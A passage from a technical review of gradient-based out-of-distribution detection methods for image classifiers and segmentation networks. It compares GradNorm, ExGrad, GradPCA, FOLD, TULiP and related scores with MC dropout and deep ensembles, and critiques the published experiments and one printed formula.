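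With many classes, the ratio of output terms is often small. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives its top class a probability of 0.6 on an ID image with a feature norm of 1.5, and 0.3 on an OOD image with a feature norm of 1. In both cases, it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes.

| | ID image | OOD image | Ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExGrad's output term | 0.64 | 0.91 | Yes |
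| ExGrad, without the factor of 2 | 0.96 | 0.91 | No |
| GradNorm's output term | 1.20 | 0.60 | Yes |
| GradNorm | 1.80 | 0.60 | Yes |

The OOD image's output term is only 1.42 times the ID image's, so the order reverses when the ID image's feature norm is 1.5 times as large as the OOD image's. For GradNorm, the same difference in feature norm widens the gap. These inputs are invented, but they match the direction of the ImageNet results. The conflict does not hurt on every dataset. With SVHN as ID and MNIST as OOD, ExGrad reached 84.0%, compared with 81.3% for its output term alone. This can happen if the ID images the classifier is unsure about also have small feature norms.

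An obvious remedy is to use one minus the output term, so that both factors are larger for ID images. Igoe and colleagues tried this, but the product reached only 74.8% on ImageNet, and they could not explain why. Inferring from the published figures, the code may have averaged the variances over the 1,000 classes instead of adding them up. The reversed term would then lie between 0.999 and 1 for every image and have almost no effect on the ranking. That would explain why the product's AUROC on each of the four OOD datasets was within about half a point of the figure that Huang and colleagues report for the feature norm alone. If this is right, the experiment did not really test the remedy.

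### The BatchGrad test

Lee and AlRegib used gradients because they expected an unfamiliar image to require the network to learn new features, and so to change its weights a lot. Igoe and colleagues object that a gradient computed at one image only concerns the prediction for that image. The network could fit the new label by distorting its outputs, whatever the effect on other images, so it needn't learn any new features.

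They designed a score called BatchGrad to test whether the need for new features explains why gradient scores work. It adds one correctly labelled training image per class to the loss, so that fitting the loss requires a real mapping from images to classes. It then averages the gradient norm over labels drawn from the prediction, as ExGrad does. If the explanation is right, the gradient of the whole network should work better than that of the last layer. It worked worse, with an average AUROC of 78.7% against 92.5% for the last layer, and they conclude that the explanation is wrong.

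The average makes this result look stronger than it is. The whole difference comes from the CIFAR-10 classifier, where the full-network version was at chance on both pairs (50.5% and 50.2%). On the other four pairs, both versions averaged about 93%. The chance scores may indicate a problem with the test. The training images add the same vector to every test image's gradient, and if that vector is very long, the norm barely changes from one test image to the next. BatchGrad therefore doesn't support Lee and AlRegib's explanation, but it is only weak evidence against it. The objection about single-image gradients is stronger and doesn't depend on this experiment.

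In the same study, Igoe and colleagues compared 16 scores on the six small pairs, and a full-network gradient score came first on three. With CIFAR-10 as ID and MNIST as OOD, one such score reached 94.7%, compared with 92.8% for the better of the two output terms. No single full-network score came first on all three pairs, and picking the best of many scores after seeing the results overstates its performance. Still, these results are a reason not to dismiss the earlier layers.

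### What the last layer can and cannot add

Gradients are certainly unnecessary for the last layer. The formula in the previous section gives the whole gradient from the features h, the softmax output p and the chosen label, so the gradient's norm, direction and any other summary can be computed from them too. A last-layer gradient contains more information than the softmax output because it includes the features, but no more than h and p together.

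The argument applies only to the last layer. Gradients in earlier layers also depend on the activations there, which h does not determine, so two images with the same h and p can have different gradients in those layers. Curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes, can also depend on the whole network. Whether this extra information helps detect OOD images is an empirical question, and several newer methods are relevant to it.

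### Gradient Short-Circuit

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, use a gradient to edit the features. Their method works in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and find the class with the largest logit.
2. Compute the gradient of that logit with respect to the features near the end of the network.
3. Set to zero the 5% of features with the largest gradients.
4. Estimate the new logits from the gradients, without a second forward pass, and compute their energy score. A high value marks ID.

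The idea is that an OOD image's high logit often comes from a few features that happen to match a class, while an ID image's high logit comes from more features. Removing the most sensitive features should therefore lower the score more for OOD images.

The reported gains are large. On a DenseNet-101, the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets was 7.9% with CIFAR-10 as ID, against 26.6% for energy and 48.7% for MSP. With CIFAR-100 as ID, it was 23.2%, against 68.5% and 80.1%. The gain was much smaller when the ID and OOD classes were similar. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the method's FPR95 was 82.4%, compared with 88.2% for energy. The main comparisons do not include GradNorm.

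Two problems make the size of these gains doubtful. In the ImageNet experiments, MSP, ODIN, energy and three other baselines have identical results on a MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-50, down to the standard deviations. Two different networks would not produce identical results, so at least one set of baselines must be wrong. The experiment on where to edit the network uses the MSP result of 80.1% as its "no short-circuit" baseline, but the method computes an energy score, so the fair baseline is energy's 68.5%.

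In Gu and colleagues' masking experiments on CIFAR-100, zeroing a random 5% of the features gave an FPR95 of 45.3%, already far better than the energy score without masking. Choosing the features by gradient lowered it to 25.8%, so the choice seems to matter, but some of the improvement must have another source.

It is also unclear how much the method relies on gradients. If the edited features feed directly into a linear last layer, the gradient of a class's logit is that class's weight vector, which is the same for every image with that predicted class. A table of weights could then replace the gradient computation. The estimate of the new logits would also be exact, but Gu and colleagues report a small average error of 0.06 to 0.10 in the energy score, which suggests that a nonlinear step followed the edited features in at least some experiments.

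On CIFAR-100, editing only the second block of layers gave a worse FPR95 (35.2%) than editing near the output (23.2%). Splitting the edit between the two places was only a little better than editing near the output alone, with an FPR95 of 22.0%, and it slightly lowered classification accuracy.

### Curvature

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier's loss curves more sharply on OOD images than on ID images. Where the loss curves sharply, a small change in the weights changes the gradient a lot. The paper estimated the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, with respect to all of the network's weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this eigenvalue was 203 on ID images, 1,228 on OOD images with similar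 content, such as CIFAR-100, and 3,417 on more distant ones, such as digits and textures. For ImageNet, the values were 702, 1,171 and 1,972.

Their detector, FOLD, does not use this full-network curvature, which is expensive to compute. It replaces the weights with the feature vector h and takes the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries) of the energy score with respect to h. Because the last layer is linear, this works out as

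trace = Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ pₖwₖ‖²

where wₖ is the weight vector of class k and the norms are L2. The formula measures how widely the weight vectors of the plausible classes are spread. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and a high value marks OOD. If the weight vectors all had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, it would reduce to Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is ExGrad's output term.

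Before computing p, FOLD divides h by its norm raised to the power α. Setting α = 1 removes the size of the features completely, while a smaller α removes only part of it. The score still depends only on h and the fixed weights of the last layer, so its results cannot show whether the curvature of the whole network is useful.

Park and colleagues tested FOLD with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as ID data. Its average AUROC was 87.2%, compared with 84.4% for MSP and 85.4% for energy. Its FPR95 was 42.4%, compared with 48.7% for MSP and 50.0% for energy. They left GradNorm out of their main comparison. They chose α using some OOD images from classes that did not appear in the test. When they chose it using only ID images, the average AUROC fell to 86.2%, still above MSP and energy but level with a simple nearest-neighbour search among the training features.

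Most of FOLD's advantage over MSP comes from rescaling the features. The table shows AUROC in percent, with the best α for each rescaled score.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 | 87.4 |
| FOLD without rescaling | 89.7 | 87.8 |
| MSP with rescaling | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| FOLD with rescaling | 92.5 | 88.7 |

Once both scores use rescaled features, the curvature formula adds less than half a point. The best α was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.2 on ImageNet, and removing the feature norm completely on the 200-class subset reduced FOLD's AUROC to 62.2%. Igoe and colleagues found a similar pattern with different scores. On average, the size of the features helped little on small datasets but was valuable on ImageNet.

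The trace of the Fisher information matrix also measures sensitivity. It is the average squared norm of the gradient of log p, over labels drawn from the model's own prediction. Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, find that this sensitivity is higher on OOD inputs, and they use the trace to connect feature size with output uncertainty. For the last layer's weights, the trace is ‖h‖₂² × Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), the squared-L2 version of ExGrad, so its factors conflict in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues also identify limitations in multiplying feature size by output uncertainty, and extend their theory to scores that add the two.

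Igoe and colleagues had already tested this trace, without describing it as Fisher information. On the six small pairs, its AUROC averaged 92.1% for the whole network and 91.9% for the last layer alone, so including the earlier layers barely changed the average.

### The direction of the gradient

A gradient's norm discards its direction, which may be the most useful information the earlier layers add. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) describes an early method that uses direction. It approximates the Fisher information matrix from the training data to find the directions in weight space that most influence the network's predictions. The paper reports that the method matched or beat existing baselines at OOD detection with less computation.

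*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) relies on the tendency of well-trained classifiers to produce similar gradients for images of the same class and only weakly related gradients for images of different classes. The gradients of ID images therefore lie close to a small subspace, with roughly one direction per class. GradPCA finds this subspace by averaging the training gradients for each class and applying principal component analysis to the averages. At test time, it takes the gradient of the largest logit, subtracts the overall average gradient and measures what fraction of the remaining vector's length lies inside the subspace. It classifies the image as OOD if that fraction is low.

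This score ignores the length of the centred gradient, so an image with an unusually large gradient can still count as ID if the gradient points in a familiar direction. The method needs no auxiliary label because it differentiates a logit instead of a loss.

Seleznova and colleagues compared detectors on six benchmarks, with two networks each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. GradPCA had the highest average AUROC and was among the top three methods in virtually every setting. It can use gradients from any layers, and the best choice of layers differed between networks. These results are better evidence for using earlier layers than the experiments with norms. They do not isolate the benefit of gradients, because GradPCA also models normal gradients from the training data, which neither GradNorm nor MSP does. The cleanest test would apply the same subspace method to h alone and to the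 gradients of earlier layers, on the same networks.

On the six benchmarks, how well each method performed also depended on how the network was trained. For each ID dataset, one network was pretrained on a large general collection of images and the other was trained only on the ID data, with similar accuracy. Methods that model the structure of ID data, including GradPCA and nearest neighbours, tended to excel on the pretrained networks. Methods that detect abnormal outputs, such as energy and ODIN, came closer to the best results on networks trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues' main ImageNet experiment used a network trained from scratch, so its ranking of scores may not hold for pretrained ones.

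## How do gradient scores compare with MC dropout and deep ensembles in image classification?

MC dropout and deep ensembles measure how much a network's output varies across different settings of its weights. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as the weights change. If the settings differ only slightly, the gradient is enough to estimate the variance, so a gradient score from a single network could in principle replace an ensemble.

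### From gradients to variance

Let f be one output of the network, such as a logit, and let g be its gradient with respect to the weights θ. If the weights move by a small amount δ, a first-order expansion gives

f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + g′δ

where g′δ multiplies each gradient entry by the matching weight change and adds up the results. Suppose δ is random with mean zero and covariance matrix S, which describes how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are related. The variance of the output is then

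Var(f) ≈ g′Sg

If every weight has the same variance σ² and the errors are independent, this becomes

Var(f) ≈ σ²‖g‖₂²

Under that assumption, the squared gradient norm ranks inputs in the same order as the output variance does.

A model with two weights shows how much depends on the assumption. Let f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, so the gradient with respect to the weights is the input (x₁, x₂).

| Input | Squared gradient norm | Variance if both weights have variance 0.01 | Variance if the weights have variances 0.001 and 0.04 |
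|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0) | 9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| B = (1, 2) | 5 | 0.05 | 0.161 |

The last column describes a model whose training inputs varied a lot in x₁ but little in x₂, so the data determined θ₁ well and θ₂ poorly. Input B is unfamiliar because its x₂ is large, and its output is more uncertain than A's. The gradient norm still ranks A above B because it contains no information about which weights the training data determined. Methods such as GradPCA recover some of that information by comparing the direction of an input's gradient with the directions of the training data's gradients.

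MC dropout also gives the weights unequal variances. Suppose dropout acts only on the features that enter the last layer, removing each with probability r and dividing the rest by 1 − r. A logit with weights wᵢ then has a variance of exactly

r/(1 − r) × Σᵢ hᵢ²wᵢ²

This is g′Sg with g = h and a variance for each weight proportional to wᵢ². A feature therefore contributes only if its weight for that class is nonzero, whereas the gradient norm of the logit counts every feature equally.

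The expansion fails when the weights differ a lot, as they can between members of a deep ensemble. The gradient at one member's weights may therefore not predict the other members' outputs. A confident softmax causes a similar problem because it is almost flat with respect to the logits. The probabilities then have a gradient near zero, even where a larger change in the weights would change the predicted class.

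Most gradient scores also differentiate a loss instead of an output, so they depend on the auxiliary label as well as the network's sensitivity. If the label is the predicted class, the loss gradient shrinks towards zero as confidence grows, no matter how sensitive the logits are.

Using the logits directly does not reliably fix this. In the last layer, the gradient of each logit with respect to its own weights is the feature vector h, so equal uncertainty in the weights gives every logit a variance of σ²‖h‖₂². In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet network, features tended to be larger on ID images, so this variance would probably have been higher on ID images than on OOD images.

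### Tests with both dropout and ensembles

Two studies compare gradient scores with both MC dropout and deep ensembles. The earlier one, *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), tested seven methods, including an ordinary network as the baseline. MC dropout used 50 passes with one dropout layer before the output, and the ensemble had five members. The gradient score was the L1 norm of the loss gradient over the trainable weights, with the predicted class as the label.

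All methods used the same small network with three convolutional layers. It was trained on either Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), with MNIST digits as OOD data, or CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. Training sets ranged from 1 to 5,000 images per class, with five runs for each size.

All methods separated test images from OOD images better as the training set grew, but the gradient score had a poor AUROC and the worst calibration. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The ensemble had good accuracy and calibration but did worse than other methods in some OOD tests, and no method was best at every training size. Valdenegro-Toro concludes that gradient methods do not estimate epistemic uncertainty correctly.

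The calibration result is weak evidence about OOD detection. A gradient norm isn't a probability, so Valdenegro-Toro rescaled the norms to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted them from 1 to get a confidence. One extreme norm can distort this scale. If the norms run from 0 to 100 but nearly all are below 5, nearly every prediction gets a confidence above 95%. Rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged as long as the ID and OOD images share one scale, so the poor AUROC is the more relevant finding, though it applies to only one label, one norm and one small network.

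The larger comparison is *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Oberdiek, 2023), a doctoral thesis by one of the inventors of the predicted-class gradient score. Oberdiek re-implemented every method and ran each five times on the same data splits. Half the classes of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class set of small photographs) served as ID data. The OOD data combined the other half of the classes with several unrelated datasets. The MNIST classifier was a small LeNet and the others were ResNet-18s. The table shows AUROC in percent on the combined OOD data.

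| Score | MNIST, 5 classes | CIFAR-10, 5 classes | CIFAR-100, 50 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.1 | 72.5 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Softmax entropy | 97.1 | 72.9 | 69.4 | 62.4 |
| Predicted-class gradient | 97.0 | 71.8 | 65.1 | 65.8 |
| GradNorm | 78.0 | 71.6 | 69.8 | 66.0 |
| MC dropout | 97.7 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 63.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.7 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 67.8 |

The ensemble beat both gradient scores on all four datasets. MC dropout beat both gradient scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but neither on Tiny ImageNet. The ensemble's lead on Tiny ImageNet is too small to be conclusive, because the gradient scores' standard deviations there were between 2 and 3 points.

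The ranking is different under FPR95. With ID as the positive class, GradNorm had the lowest rate of these six scores on CIFAR-10 (81.1%) and CIFAR-100 (82.8%), and the predicted-class gradient had the lowest on Tiny ImageNet (83.9%, compared with 93.8% for the ensemble). All of these rates are too high for practical use. The classifiers were also weak, and the single network was only 56% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 36% on Tiny ImageNet.

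### How the label and the OOD data change the ranking

Oberdiek attributes GradNorm's failure on MNIST to the classifier's high confidence, and the last-layer formula shows how this happens. Two predictions over five classes can serve as an example, with top probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other four classes.

| Output term | Top probability 0.999 | Top probability 0.99 | Ratio, larger to smaller |
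|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted-class label | 0.002 | 0.020 | 10 |
| Uniform label (GradNorm) | 1.598 | 1.580 | 1.01 |

With the uniform label, the output term is close to its maximum for both predictions, so a 2% difference in feature norm can reverse their order. With the predicted-class label, reversing it would take a tenfold difference. GradNorm's AUROC against the held-out digits 5 to 9 was 39.2%, so the unfamiliar digits usually scored higher than the familiar ones. The predicted-class gradient reached 92.8%, the same as MSP.

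The type of OOD data also matters. The next table gives AUROC in percent separately for held-out classes of the same dataset, which are hard to detect, and for MNIST digits, which look nothing like the training photographs.

| Score | CIFAR-10: held-out classes | CIFAR-10: digits | Tiny ImageNet: held-out classes | Tiny ImageNet: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 64.6 | 79.6 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
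| Predicted-class gradient | 65.3 | 76.2 | 57.5 | 50.2 |
| GradNorm | 54.6 | 87.4 | 57.4 | 78.4 |
| MC dropout | 63.5 | 83.0 | 61.1 | 71.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 66.9 | 81.3 | 60.7 | 65.3 |

GradNorm was the best of these scores at detecting digits but the worst, or nearly the worst, at detecting held-out classes. It would therefore do better than an ensemble on an OOD test made up mostly of distant images, and worse on one made up of similar classes.

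The CIFAR-100 results for both gradient scores appear to contain an experimental error. Against the held-out classes, both scores have an AUROC of exactly 50.00% with no variation over five runs, although they normally rank images differently. These classes make up about a tenth of the OOD images, so correcting the error would probably raise the combined CIFAR-100 results of both scores by only about a point.

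When Oberdiek trained the same ResNet-18 on larger and larger subsets of the Tiny ImageNet classes, the AUROC of the gradient scores, MC dropout and the ensemble stayed level or fell. In the first table, gradient scores appear to improve as the number of classes grows, but the datasets also differ in image content and classifier accuracy, and either could explain the pattern.

The two studies also disagree about how to summarise a predicted-class gradient. Valdenegro-Toro found the L1 norm best on most measures. Oberdiek found that the largest absolute entry beat the L1 norm by 14 AUROC points on Tiny ImageNet, and that the most negative entry did better still, so the thesis uses it. In the last layer, if the features are never negative, the most negative entry is −(1 − MSP) times the largest feature. The score is then still close to MSP, but it depends on one feature instead of their sum.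 A poor choice of norm could account for part of the poor result in the 2021 study.

Both MSP and the predicted-class gradient can be overconfident far from the training data. On two simple two-dimensional datasets, Oberdiek found that both assigned low uncertainty to points far from the decision boundary, including points far from any training example.

### Can a single network replace an ensemble?

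Wang and Ji argue that one trained network is enough to measure epistemic uncertainty, without the original training data. Their argument has three steps:

1. With unlimited training data, the posterior over the weights narrows to a Gaussian around the trained values, so adding a little Gaussian noise to the weights imitates sampling from the posterior.
2. A well-trained network has gradients near zero around ID inputs, so a larger gradient suggests an unfamiliar input.
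3. For small noise, ExGrad is proportional to an upper bound on how much the noise changes the prediction, measured by KL divergence.

The first step doesn't establish that the weights are equally uncertain. The proof relies on both covariance matrices shrinking to zero, but the ranking of inputs depends on their shape. In the two-weight example, a thousand times more data would shrink the variances from 0.001 and 0.04 to 0.000001 and 0.00004. The second weight would still be 40 times as uncertain as the first, so the gradient norm would still rank the inputs in the wrong order. For finite data, Wang and Ji derive an error bound that becomes small when the number of training examples is much larger than the square of the number of weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so it would need far more than a hundred trillion examples. Wang and Ji acknowledge that the assumptions are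 hard to satisfy but argue that they don't have to hold strictly.

The second step assumes that all inputs near an ID example share its label. Ambiguous ID inputs break this assumption and can have large gradients, so the score would still mix aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

The bound in the third step is correct but doesn't guarantee the same ranking, since an input with a higher bound can have a lower true value. A second-order expansion gives a closer link. If every weight receives independent noise with variance σ², the expected KL divergence is approximately

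(σ²/2) × Σₖ pₖ‖∇ log pₖ‖₂²

This equals σ²/2 times the trace of the Fisher information, which is the squared-norm version of ExGrad. Wang and Ji's square-root weights are a practical adjustment and don't follow from this relationship.

The experiments on REGrad, the paper's proposed method, don't include a deep ensemble, and their dropout baseline adds a dropout layer to a network that was trained without dropout. They also include a Laplace approximation, which uses the training data to fit a Gaussian to the posterior of the last-layer weights. REGrad gives later layers extra weight and averages gradients over the input and 100 noisy copies of it, so it needs more than one prediction per input even though it uses a single network. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over two OOD datasets for each ID dataset.

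| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 97.9 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 47.8 |
| ExGrad | 97.8 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 78.5 |
| Inserted dropout | 97.3 | 88.5 | 87.7 | 58.4 |
| Laplace approximation | 97.9 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 78.3 |
| REGrad with both additions | 98.5 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 83.6 |

REGrad beats entropy by 0.6 to 2.4 points on the first three datasets and by 36 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gap depends on an unusually weak baseline, since entropy did worse than guessing there. The ResNet-152 was often more confident on OOD images than on ID ones. Gradients can therefore help when the softmax fails badly, but they may not help as much on a typical CIFAR-100 network.

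With CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, most of the improvement over ExGrad came from giving later layers more weight. The square-root weighting raised AUROC from 80.0% to 81.4%, adding the layer weights raised it to 87.3%, and adding the noisy copies raised it to 88.1%. Using only the last layer, without the noisy copies, gave 86.7%. With SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, using only the last layer gave a lower AUROC than weighting all layers equally (88.2% versus 90.2%).

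REGrad's reported advantage over GradNorm probably comes from scoring GradNorm in the wrong direction. Wang and Ji report an AUROC of 10.7% for GradNorm with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, which would make sense if they treated high values as a sign of OOD. Reversing the score gives 89.3%. The same correction gives 89.3% with CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, slightly above REGrad's 88.1%.

### Simulating an ensemble with weight noise

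Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TULiP*, take the link between gradients and variance as the basis for a detector. They imagine disturbing the network during training, letting training continue, and asking how far the final output would move. They derive an upper bound on that movement under the assumption that the network behaves almost linearly in its weights throughout training. The detector then estimates the bound from the finished network, without repeating any training:

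1. Add small random noise to all the weights ten times and record how much the logits change. For very small noise, the average squared change divided by the noise variance equals the squared norm of the logits' gradient.
2. Shift the weights slightly along the line from their average starting values to their trained values, and record how much the logits change.
3. Subtract a multiple of the second measurement from the first. The trained weights are the accumulated result of all the training gradients, so a strong response in the second step suggests that the input resembles the training data.
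4. Use the result to set how widely the ten noisy outputs spread around the original one. Average their softmax outputs and compute the entropy. A high value marks OOD.

Without the subtraction, the measurement amounts to the squared gradient norm of the logits, which on ImageNet was only slightly larger for OOD images than for ID images. Including the subtraction raised AUROC by over 15 points on OOD images that differ strongly from ImageNet. This fits the two-weight example, in which the gradient norm fails because it contains no information about the training data.

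The classification experiments use OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that tests detectors on the same pre-trained networks. It reports results separately for near-OOD data, which resemble the ID data, and far-OOD data, which do not. The table shows AUROC in percent, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
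| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Softmax entropy | 88.1 / 90.8 | 80.6 / 78.1 | 83.6 / 90.5 | 76.6 / 86.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| MC dropout | 87.7 / 91.0 | 80.4 / 77.6 | 83.3 / 90.2 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| TULiP | 89.4 / 92.3 | 80.8 / 78.8 | 83.8 / 91.1 | 78.4 / 88.9 |

TULiP improved on plain softmax entropy in every column, by 0.2 to 1.8 points on near-OOD data and 0.5 to 2.6 points on far-OOD data. Energy did better than TULiP on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. The comparison leaves out GradNorm and deep ensembles, so it doesn't show how close TULiP comes to the ensemble it imitates. Zhang and colleagues compared their theoretical bound with an exact ensemble, but only on a toy regression problem with an infinitely wide network.

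MC dropout appears to add almost nothing to MSP in this table, but the ImageNet result doesn't test this. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, MC dropout's AUROC and FPR95 match MSP's to the last published digit. A standard ResNet-50 has no dropout layers, so every pass would give the same prediction even with dropout left on. The match also suggests that the MC dropout score was the MSP of the averaged prediction, since entropy gave different values from MSP and mutual information would have been zero for every image.

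The same study shows that a score's performance can depend strongly on how the network was trained. With newer ResNet-50 weights that classify ImageNet more accurately, the energy score's AUROC fell from 75.9% to 54.4% on near-OOD data and from 89.5% to 51.4% on far-OOD data. TULiP's AUROC fell less, to 66.8% on near-OOD and 74.4% on far-OOD data, but the largest logit alone did better than both methods, with 69.2% and 76.5%.

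### When sampling helps

If sampling captures a lack of knowledge, it should help most when a network has little training data. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, with at most 5,000 training images. Their Bayesian networks learn a mean and a variance for every weight, and average the predictions of 500 sampled sets of weights at test time. The study did not use MC dropout, deep ensembles or gradient scores. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over four OOD datasets.

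| Training data | Ordinary network: softmax entropy | Bayesian network: entropy of averaged prediction | Bayesian network: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MNIST digits | 46.8 | 85.8 | 86.7 |
| 1,000 MNIST digits | 73.3 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| 5,000 MNIST digits | 79.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 90.5 | 91.2 | 68.7 |

The Bayesian advantage was largest with 500 digits, when the ordinary network was more confident on handwritten characters from other alphabets than on digits. Its AUROC for detecting those characters was only 14.5%, compared with 99.1% for the entropy of the Bayesian network's averaged prediction.

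Sampling may not explain all of the Bayesian network's advantage in AUROC. With 500 digits, the Bayesian network was also more accurate, at 92.6% against 84.2%. With 5,000 digits, the accuracies were within a point of each other but the AUROC gap was still 16 points, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap. However, the two networks were also trained differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from that of averaging 500 predictions.

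On CIFAR-10, both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the averaged prediction's advantage shrank to less than a point. Pre-training gives the ordinary network much of the information that a small training set lacks, which would leave less for sampling to improve.

The benefit of sampling also varied in Oberdiek's thesis, which proposes a detector that learns from artificial OOD examples made by a generative network. Adding MC dropout to the detector raised AUROC from 79.3% to 95.0% on Tiny ImageNet but only from 80.1% to 80.8% on CIFAR-100. Most of the Tiny ImageNet gain came from images unlike the training photographs. AUROC rose from 61.7% to 99.8% on MNIST digits, but only from 59.2% to 62.0% on held-out classes.

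The choice of score can matter more than the choice between sampling and gradients. In Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiment, the same 500 sampled networks gave an AUROC of 91.2% with entropy and 68.7% with mutual information. They attribute the lower figure to the simple Gaussian prior on the weights. If that prior kept the sampled weights close together, the networks would nearly always agree, and mutual information, which measures their disagreement, would be low for nearly every image. The highest AUROC in that experiment, 92.6%, came from averaging the logits over the samples and using the largest as the score.

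Studies that compare gradients with sampling use different scores for the sampled predictions. Valdenegro-Toro used entropy and the maximum probability. For methods that separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, Oberdiek used the epistemic part, which for dropout and ensembles would normally be mutual information. The 22-point gap between entropy and mutual information on CIFAR-10 is larger than any gap between a gradient score and a sampling method in the thesis's combined results.

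## How is a gradient score computed for every pixel?

A segmentation network makes a separate prediction for every pixel, so every pixel has its own loss and its own gradient. One backward pass on the sum of the pixel losses gives only the sum of their gradients, from which the individual gradients can't be recovered. Separate gradients therefore seem to require a separate backward pass for each pixel. Maag and Riedlinger estimate about a million passes for a high-resolution image, which would take almost 17 minutes even at one millisecond each.

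Storing the gradients is also a problem. With 256 features and 19 classes, the last layer has 4,864 weights, so a million gradients contain nearly five billion numbers.

Maag and Riedlinger avoid both problems by using the structure of the last layer. In many segmentation networks, this layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear classifier to each pixel's feature vector without mixing in neighbouring pixels. As in image classification, the norm of each pixel's last-layer gradient is therefore a feature norm times an output term, and computing it needs no backward pass. In the example above, the calculation uses 275 numbers per pixel instead of 4,864.

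### The algorithm

The method, pixel-wise gradient norms (PGN), has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network once. At each pixel, keep the softmax output p and the feature vector h that enters the last layer.
2. Choose an auxiliary label for each pixel. PGN-oh uses the predicted class as a one-hot label, and PGN-uni uses the uniform label.
3. Combine p and the label into an output vector s, which has one entry per class.
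4. Multiply the norm of s by the norm of h to get the pixel's score.
5. Mark pixels above a threshold as OOD, and join neighbouring marked pixels into regions.

For step 4, Maag and Riedlinger tried five exponents q (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 2) in

‖a‖_q = (Σᵢ |aᵢ|^q)^(1/q)

When q is below 1, this is not a true norm, because the sum of two vectors can be longer than their lengths combined. It still measures size, but it gives small entries more weight than a higher q would.

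The method also works if the last layer has a larger filter. With a 3×3 filter, the features of nine neighbouring pixels replace h, and the gradient is still a product.

### An error in the printed formula

Step 3 needs the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit. The standard result, derived earlier for image classifiers, is

sₖ = pₖ − yₖ

Maag and Riedlinger instead print

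sₖ = pₖ(1 − yₖ)

The printed derivative differs from the standard one, and a small example shows that the standard one is correct. For the prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) with the uniform label, the loss is 2.0323. Raising the second logit by 0.01 moves the prediction slightly closer to uniform, and the loss falls to 2.0294. The standard derivative for that logit is 0.05 − 1/3 = −0.283, which is negative as it should be when the loss falls, while the printed one is 0.05 × 2/3 = +0.033, which would mean the loss rises.

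The derivatives must also sum to zero, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The entries of p − y sum to zero, but the printed entries are never negative and, with the uniform label, sum to 1 − 1/C.

The slip is in the derivative of the softmax function. One line contains the sum Σₖ pₖ∇zⱼ, which equals ∇zⱼ because the probabilities add up to 1, but the next line has pⱼ∇zⱼ instead.

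The error has little effect on PGN-oh. The printed entries are correct for every class except the predicted one, which gets 0 instead of −(1 − MSP). At q = 1, the printed score is exactly half the true gradient norm, so it ranks pixels identically. At other exponents, the ranking can change somewhat, but the score is still zero when the predicted class has probability 1 and positive otherwise.

Küchler, Kröll and colleagues (2024) also use this formula for the predicted class, with q = 2, in *Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation*. The score is one of several inputs to their model for finding wrongly labelled car parts in insurance photographs.

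### What the uniform-label score measures

For PGN-uni, the error changes the meaning of the score. Every yₖ is 1/C, so the printed output vector is just p multiplied by the constant (C − 1)/C. At q = 0.5, the score is

PGN-uni = (C − 1)/C × (Σₖ √pₖ)² × ‖h‖₀.₅

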